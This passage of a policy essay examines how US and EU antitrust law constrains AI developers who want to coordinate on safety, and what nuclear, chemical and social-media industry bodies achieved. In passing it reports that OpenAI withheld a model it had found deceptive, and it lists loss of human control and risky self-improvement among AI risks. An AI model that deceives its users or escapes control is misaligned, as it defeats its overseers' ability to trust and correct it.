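An industry body without legal authority may be too weak to restrain its members, and it may also be illegal. Antitrust law protects competition by limiting what rivals may agree to do, and it is especially strict when they agree to produce less.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, or in themselves. If rivals fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, a court will usually find the agreement illegal without considering their motives or the results.

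An agreement to pause AI development is formally a restriction on output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such restrictions per se. That case concerned limits on televised college football, and the Court applied the rule of reason instead because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. AI developers could not use this argument, since OpenAI does not need Google's consent to sell a model. A better argument might be that judges have too little experience of safety pauses to condemn them all in advance.

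Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. OpenAI broke no antitrust rule by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because it decided alone. Its charter is a less clear case. The charter promises that if another careful project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it, and will work out the details case by case. Felstead argues that a promise merely to stop competing would be OpenAI's own decision, but that settling the details with the other project could create an illegal agreement.

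This requirement creates a dilemma for anyone designing an industry body. In the game between two developers, a pact deters cheating only if the members can detect and penalise a breach. But a written commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties are also a plaintiff's best evidence that the companies made an agreement. A vague understanding is harder to attack in court but also easier to break.

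The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Suppose 30 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreed slowdown made the service worth 5% less for a year. Each subscriber has lost $12. Their combined loss is $360 million, which triples to $1.08 billion. The plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one defendant. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a pact even if they think it would probably survive in court.

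### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code barred its members from discussing prices until a customer had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

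The case for pacing also treats competition as a danger to the public. Its advocates can point out that a bridge built too cheaply endangers hundreds of people, whereas an uncontrolled AI system might endanger everyone. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason, at least if independent tests triggered each pause. But the 1978 ruling did not depend on how many people bad engineering could kill. The Court said that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

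Developers have more freedom to make an agreement if they can show that it improves competition. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court called for a fuller inquiry before condemning limits that a dentists' association had placed on its members' advertising, because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims and the limits might have made advertisements more reliable. Customers also find it hard to tell whether a model is honest. A shared test of deception could help them choose between models, and developers would then compete to score well.

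This argument is strongest for dangers to the buyer. Someone who pays for a model wants it to tell the truth about what it has done, but may not care whether it helps a stranger make a biological weapon. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company that was not using the models. Cooperation on product quality is therefore easier to defend under antitrust law than cooperation on the catastrophic risks that most worry advocates of joint decisions.

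Agreements to slow innovation can also lead to antitrust suits. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. They had allegedly held back equipment that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back a possible danger. But a plaintiff could describe both as agreements to develop technology more slowly.

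### When the body itself is liable

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes safety codes for boilers, and many states and cities have made them law. In 1971, one company dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A small rival, Hydrolevel, had a new version with a time delay. A vice-president of the dominant company sat on the society's subcommittee for this part of the code. He helped draft an inquiry about time delays, and the subcommittee's chairman replied on the society's letterhead, implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. The dominant company's salesmen then showed the letter to customers.

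In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for its volunteers' scheme, even though its leaders had not approved the scheme and the society had gained nothing from it. The volunteers had appeared to speak for the society, and its reputation meant that their statements could ruin a competitor. The Court reasoned that the threat of damages would make the society supervise its committees.

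The planned Standards Authority would face the same risk if it borrowed technical staff from its founders. Suppose an OpenAI engineer on one of its committees writes an opinion that a competitor's safeguards fail the standard, and banks cancel their orders with the competitor. The competitor could sue the Authority even if the Authority's chief executive had never seen the opinion. The Authority could reduce the danger by barring members' employees from ruling on rivals' products, requiring an independent second reader and giving the affected company a quick appeal.

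A fair written procedure is not enough if members abuse it. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential fire-safety code and vote against allowing plastic pipes at its annual meeting. The plastic pipes lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the campaign was not immune from antitrust law as an attempt to influence government, even though many governments routinely adopted the code.

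Expelling a member also carries legal risk. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative does not automatically break the law by expelling a member, unless it has market power or controls something that competitors need. So a body that offers little can expel members with fairly little legal risk, but the threat of expulsion deters nobody. If the large cloud companies agreed to refuse service to expelled developers, expulsion would be a severe penalty but would also look much more like an illegal boycott. Raising *V*, the value of membership in the earlier deterrence condition, therefore also raises the legal risk.

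Public supervision can reduce this risk, as two Supreme Court cases on American stock exchanges show. In 1963, the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their telephone links to two Dallas brokers without giving the brokers a reason or a hearing. No agency had the power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975, the Court let exchanges fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority over those rates and the SEC was actively using it. A supervised self-regulator can therefore have some protection from antitrust law as well as the power to punish.

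### Five joint acts, from safest to riskiest

Felstead thinks joint testing and incident sharing are unlikely to cause serious antitrust trouble, but that an agreement to pause would be very risky. The ranking below extends that distinction to five things an industry body might do.

1. Sharing a vulnerability is the safest. A warning that a certain prompt defeats safeguards helps every developer protect its customers and does not limit what any of them sells. The risk comes from what else the companies discuss, such as prices or launch dates, which is why the Frontier Model Forum's agreement restricts how members may use the information.

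2. Agreeing a test is nearly as safe if each company may still release a model that does badly. Buyers get results they can compare, and developers have a reason to improve them. The danger lies in a test that favours the founders' models or in a committee that misuses its position, as in the *Hydrolevel* case.

3. Reporting incidents is somewhat riskier because a useful report may describe an unreleased model, and so reveal a developer's progress and perhaps its launch date. Independent staff could receive the full report and pass on only what others need in order to protect themselves.

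4. Agreeing a release threshold is much riskier, because members now limit what they will sell. A safety certificate for models that pass would be easier to defend than a promise to withhold those that fail, since customers could still buy a model without the certificate.

5. Agreeing a speed limit is the riskiest. It would slow safe and dangerous models alike, and its purpose is to reduce competition in developing them. A court could easily treat it as a restriction on output and condemn it without considering whether the extra time made anyone safer.

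The details of an act can move it up or down this order. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, each developer could sign a separate contract with a shared auditor. Felstead finds this more defensible than a contract among the developers, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. But if Anthropic's model failed a test and OpenAI had to stop work, one competitor's result would still reduce another's output.

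Antitrust law treats separate and joint decisions differently. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before letting a new model do research, and OpenAI can copy that policy after reading about it. But if the two companies promise each other to wait 14 days, they may have broken the law.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

Amodei published his call for coordination on 12 September. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four developers in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States.

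The plaintiffs rely mainly on the public endorsements that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave Amodei's proposals, and also cite the employees' July petition. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Their weakest point is the alleged agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and held that similar behaviour by competitors alone was not enough. "Dario is right" expresses an opinion without specifying what SpaceXAI will do, by when, or what it expects from the others. The petition is even weaker evidence, because its signatories asked the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects people who petition the government,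 even when they want less competition.

The plaintiffs must also show a loss. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the alleged agreement, so it is hard to argue that the product stagnated. The plaintiffs would need to show that a better model would have arrived sooner, and that its absence reduced the value of a $20 subscription. OpenAI also had a separate reason to withhold GPT-6.1, which it had found to be deceptive.

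The plaintiffs could still win, because an agreement need not be a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court allowed a judge to infer an agreement when film distributors received the same proposal, knew that the others had received it too, and then all acted on it. Amodei's essay could count as the proposal. Lehane's statement that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks is more useful to the plaintiffs than the public replies, because it suggests there were private talks, and the plaintiffs could demand records of them if the case goes ahead. Those records would help the defendants if the talks covered only tests and incident reports, as they may have.

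No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, which is normal for a case less than three months old. Even if the judge dismisses the suit, it gives companies a practical reason for caution, because anything their executives write about a joint slowdown may appear in a future complaint.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July. Banks's office calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The sponsors emphasise Chinese companies that copy American models by distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* lists only sharing threat information and assistance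 as permitted activities for companies (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes considerably further and would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. Besides theft and distillation by countries such as China, these risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and self-improvement that makes such outcomes substantially more likely. The exemption could therefore cover a release threshold and perhaps a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

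Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of their conduct that served another purpose was insubstantial. This could be difficult because Amodei has argued that coordinated pacing would preserve the companies' commercial advantage, and a plaintiff would quote him. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

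The bill has two weaknesses. It requires notice but not approval, so companies could begin a pause as soon as they sent the notice. It also keeps the notice secret, so customers and excluded competitors would not learn of the pause from it. A short public summary and a fixed end date would let outsiders check whether the companies were using safety as an excuse, without revealing how to exploit a dangerous model.

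Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case for the bill. It comes from people who had developed a similar proposal at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. It gives the example of developers that want to let the government examine unreleased models for longer than 30 days. No developer would want to delay its launch while rivals went ahead, but an agreement among them to delay could be an illegal restriction on output.

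They also cite evidence that companies already avoid useful conversations. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation. Members had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony is good evidence that the law discourages some cooperation, though it comes from an organisation whose members would benefit from an exemption. Personal rivalries and commercial secrecy may also discourage cooperation, and an exemption would not remove them.

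PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* lists the bill as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy legislation earlier in 2026. Amodei was still asking for a waiver in September.

### The wider request and the administration's reply

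AI companies have also sought a broader exemption than the bill's sponsors described. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. By calling this "moat-digging", the administration accused them of using safety to protect themselves from competitors.

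A slowdown alone would do little to protect the members from competition, because outsiders could catch up while the members waited. The accusation that members are seeking such protection is more plausible if they also obtain rules that raise outsiders' costs. But members could also profit from a slowdown by spending less on training. Each spends enormous sums because its rivals do, so if all of them trained fewer models, none would lose ground to the others. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent this kind of agreement.

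FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies that request safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be compatible, because an exemption could cover the years before regulation takes effect. But a company that expected a law soon would have little need for an exemption. Congress could ease the suspicion by making any exemption expire after two or three years.

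Huamani reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. The administration and some senators opposed a broad exemption, so it had little chance in 2026.

### What antitrust experts prefer

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts it had chosen from across the political spectrum. The survey asked how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. The experts could answer that existing law was sufficient or that companies needed an exemption or guidance.

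The most common answer was to oppose an exemption but welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. Some experts saw no need for either. One of them wanted the government to regulate AI directly because the big developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another thought a standards organisation could work within current law. One expert preferred guidance because it is easier to withdraw than a statute, and worried that if safety could justify less competition, companies would soon use other social goals the same way. At least one expert would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

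The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many gave each answer, so the survey shows the range of opinion better than how common each view was. Still, almost none of the respondents wanted Congress to write a special exemption, which is striking for a group assembled by a business lobby.

### Ways to cooperate without a broad exemption

Existing law offers more protection than the public debate suggests. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several routes to collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. One possible route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If companies notify the government of a joint research venture, courts judge the venture under the rule of reason, and companies that lose a case pay only actual damages instead of triple. Joint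 work on tests would probably qualify.

The act gives similar protection to organisations that write standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. This protection covers the organisation but not the companies taking part, so the Standards Authority might be protected while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The act also excludes joint ventures that restrict what members may sell. Felstead suggests adding an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

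Agency guidance could help with the less risky acts. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. Under the old guidelines, the agencies usually presumed cooperation lawful if the partners together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with theirs. The leading AI developers would often meet neither condition, so they would need guidance written for them. Such guidance would describe the agencies' intentions but would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

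A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Answers often take months, which Just Security considers too slow for urgent security work. But during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A standing letter covering incident reports could also settle the terms before an emergency, so engineers would not need to consult lawyers each time.

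The government could sponsor an agreement between companies to delay together. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies an antitrust defence if they join a voluntary agreement that officials have arranged for national defence and continue to supervise. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive method would work. Such an agreement would provide the public oversight that the Banks–Schiff bill lacks, but it depends on the administration, which has shown no interest in helping the companies slow down.

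Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption and would instead set rules for safety talks until Washington has what they call real leadership. The talks could borrow methods from trade associations, whose lawyers approve an agenda and attend every meeting, and whose independent staff collect sensitive figures and circulate only totals. Publishing the minutes and admitting smaller developers would make it harder for the leading ones to use safety talks as cover for a private deal. These precautions suit talks about vulnerabilities, tests and incidents. They cannot make an agreed speed limit on AI development legal, and minutes recording an agreement to restrict output would help prove that it existed.

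If Congress set the speed limit, most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. The companies could help draft the limit and lobby for it together without having to promise one another anything.

### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. Companies can defend an agreement if they prove that it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition.

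Regulation 2023/1066 exempts some joint research from this prohibition. Felstead quotes its reasoning that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. But the exemption generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and it does not protect agreements to limit output. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices, and this was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

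## What industry bodies did in nuclear power, chemicals and online extremism

Antitrust law has not stopped companies in other industries from forming joint safety bodies. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since about 1980, chemical companies have shared an environmental code for more than thirty years, and social media companies exchange digital fingerprints of terrorist videos. Unlike the planned Standards Authority, these bodies already have track records.

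### Nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had recovered from the same fault eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on.

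The utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers borrowed from other utilities, who know from their own work where problems are likely to be. Ho Nieh chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes him as calling INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

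The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO's president showed the grades, with names, to a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives, who knew exactly what a bad grade meant. The public does not see INPO's reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep its copies secret, partly because INPO might otherwise stop supplying them.

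Insurance gives the grades some financial weight. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. He also argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, had made the plants insure one another, because every reactor owner must contribute if an accident causes more damage than ordinary insurance covers. But in 1979 the law capped that contribution at $5 million per reactor, little compared with the cost of a plant, so INPO's founders probably worried more that another accident would turn the public and the government against nuclear power altogether. Congress raised the cap to $63 million in 1988, and it is now about $158 million.

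INPO cannot close a plant. It had criticised Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room, and on 31 March it ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate and that senior management was at fault. The company's chairman and its president soon left, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

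Years of bad private grades from INPO changed little at Peach Bottom while the plant was running and earning money. INPO's criticism became hard to ignore once the plant's owner had to persuade the NRC that the company had changed. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study by King and Lenox mainly about the chemical industry, reports that by 2000 INPO had given the NRC its own assessment of a plant only twice, and that one of those cases led to a shutdown.

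### How much of the nuclear record belongs to INPO

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, gave these figures in 2010 to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. By then, the typical reactor produced 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year.

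A weaker piece of the industry's evidence is 2009 testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that no American commercial plant had injured a member of the public through radiation in more than fifty years. This record cannot show INPO's effect because the period includes Three Mile Island and the two decades before INPO existed.

The better performance has several other explanations. The NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms after 1979. Utilities closed some of their worst plants, which raised the fleet's average. Many reactors also moved from regulated monopolies into competitive electricity markets, where a shutdown cost the owner more. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that this change, together with mergers between operators, raised output by about 10%. INPO's own head of industry strategy says the utilities' teams deserve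 most of the credit (American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026)).

Camacho cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no similar plants outside it to compare and have to assume what would have happened without it. INPO very likely helped, because it trained people and passed on lessons about the kinds of mistake that cause shutdowns, but nobody can say how much.

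INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had found the damage in time.

INPO now has a free-rider problem that it did not have with the utilities. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hopes to join. A third, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of these companies have never built a reactor and were not around for the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An accident at one of them would still harm every utility that has paid for INPO's inspections.

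The NRC plans to inspect power plants less, and Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO's reputation as a strong industry body is helping to reduce public inspection, whereas critics usually fear that a weak body will prevent regulation. Yet Peach Bottom suggests that INPO's influence depends on the NRC's backing.

### The chemical industry writes a code

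In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. King and Lenox report that the public blamed chemical companies in general, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

The chemical industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

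Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by 2000. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The earlier condition for deterrence used *prV* as the expected penalty, where *r* is the chance that the body punishes a breach. Here *r* was zero, so the expected penalty was also zero, however many breaches the body found and however valuable membership was.

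King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous a spill would be, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year:

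relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive result means that the facility was dirtier than others of its size and type. Without this adjustment, members would have looked dirtier simply because they were large. Only 130 companies were members in 1990, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. After 1990, the annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

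The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

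### Did joining change anything?

As with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies that joined may have differed from the rest before joining. Some may have expected trouble with pollution, and others may already have planned to reduce it. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining.

The researchers used the fact that a company joins the programme with all of its plants. Suppose a company has a plant in New Jersey and another in Louisiana, and joins because of political pressure in New Jersey. The Louisiana plant then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing many such plants with similar ones outside the programme should show the effect of membership. The method fails if the pressure in New Jersey also leads the company to develop a cleaner process that it then uses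 in Louisiana.

The version they published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. An earlier draft with fewer plants had found no effect on average and increases of 7–9% in some of its calculations. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

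A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can reduce the pressure on bad companies, because outsiders find it harder to identify them once good and bad companies display the same badge.

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. The estimate fell to 0.66 when they instead matched members with similar non-members. Even at that lower rate, membership would save about $180 million a year.

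An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A company therefore has good reason to follow a colleague's advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks, but following advice on cutting pollution may cost it money and bring it little in return. This would explain why the same programme, with the same lack of penalties, did well on explosions and badly on pollution.

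### What outside certification added

Responsible Care members had promised to be open with the public. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 facilities with nine questions about their policies, and only about 19 facilities answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information the programme required, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

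The association then turned to outside auditors. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it replied to Lenox's criticism by saying that it had modernised the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, all members had to get outside certification of their management systems and renew it every three years. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

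Later results are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 and also found no significant effect. They suggest that members were already following the safety rules in their own interest, which left the auditors little to improve.

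These studies give reason to doubt that auditors can fix a weak industry body. Responsible Care's auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety risks, so a company could be certified even if its targets were modest. The White House Accord on AI has the same weakness, because its outside assessors check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

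Responsible Care may have been better at protecting the chemical industry's reputation than at reducing its pollution. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and that this effect shrank once the industry had formed Responsible Care. Together with the pollution studies, this suggests that members got much of the benefit they wanted without becoming cleaner than their competitors. Investors and the public may have had good reason to feel reassured, since accidents did fall in the early years. But when members mainly fear for their reputation, an industry body can give them what they want by changing what people think.

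### Social media companies share fingerprints

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members now include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all build AI models.

GIFCT's main tool is a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, videos and documents. When one member finds a terrorist video, it computes the video's hash, a string of numbers, and adds it to the database. Another member computes the hash of each new upload and checks the database for a match. If it finds one, it reviews the video under its own rules rather than removing it automatically. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, and the companies exchange no data about their users.

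On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, but others copied it. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies and said it had stopped 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 had appeared on the site. People had cropped, filmed or re-edited the video, so a fingerprint of one version did not always match another. Facebook shared the fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions with other companies.

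GIFCT afterwards became an independent organisation and created a procedure for alerting its members during an attack. Its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts 35 uses of the procedure since 2019, 14 of them in 2025. At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items. More than 90,000 of the hashes came from the Christchurch attack.

These numbers measure how much the companies share, not how much less violent material people see. In May 2022, the streaming site Twitch stopped a gunman's broadcast of his attack in Buffalo, New York, within two minutes (Kramer, 2022, *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*). This did little good because copies spread on other sites. One copy on Streamable, a video site that joined GIFCT only later, drew more than three million views.

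The error rate is also unknown. By the end of 2025, members had left feedback on only about 2% of the hashes. Nearly all of it agreed with the original label, but members do not choose hashes for feedback at random, so it is weak evidence about the other 98%. Mistakes matter because a video of an atrocity can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another. In GIFCT's early years, the Counter Extremism Project complained that the forum disclosed too little about how companies used the database (*GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*). GIFCT has since published much more and commissioned a review of what belongs in the database (GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*). It could also publish how many matches members find, how many they confirm and how long the material stays online.

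Membership has caused disputes too. For years only founding companies sat on the board, though an outside human rights review recommended a broader one in 2021. WIRED reported in 2024 that the board had turned down TikTok's application for membership. TikTok joined in 2025, along with Anthropic and five others, and members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026. GIFCT had 44 members in November, and it is opening another elected board seat and reforming its outside advisory body (GIFCT, 2026).

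X (formerly Twitter) left GIFCT in 2025. According to GIFCT's report, X wanted to focus on internal safety work. X lost access to shared tools but kept its users, and GIFCT had no way to make it stay. Musk owns X, and his AI company has also stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum.

### The three bodies side by side

| | INPO | Responsible Care | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Visits to every plant about every two years | Self-assessment at first, outside certification of management systems from 2005 | Review of a member's published policies, but no regular inspection of its platform |
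| Penalties | Bad grades shown to other chief executives, effects on insurance, a report to the NRC | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Loss of access to shared tools |
| Free riders | No utilities, but several new reactor companies | Most chemical companies, though they are smaller on average | Platforms that host what members remove |
| Shared reputation | Very strong, since one accident threatens every plant | Strong after Bhopal | Weaker, since people can blame a particular platform |
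| Legal backstop | The NRC can shut down a plant | Agencies enforce pollution and safety laws, but not the codes | Strong in the EU, weak in the United States |

In the EU, platforms must remove terrorist material within an hour of an official order and can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. This law applies whether or not a platform belongs to GIFCT.

INPO has the best reputation of the three bodies, and also the strongest inspections, penalties and public regulator. Three cases are too few to show which of these made the difference. King and Lenox give most weight to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care offers a slightly better test, because in 2005 the association strengthened its inspections but still let members set their own targets. Pollution and accidents did not noticeably change. Inspection probably does little good without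 a demanding standard and a real penalty, although more thorough inspectors than Responsible Care's might have achieved something without either.

The policy researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Non-members can still get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, so it is hard to recruit the companies that most need to improve unless customers, insurers or the law treat members differently.

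### What insurers could add

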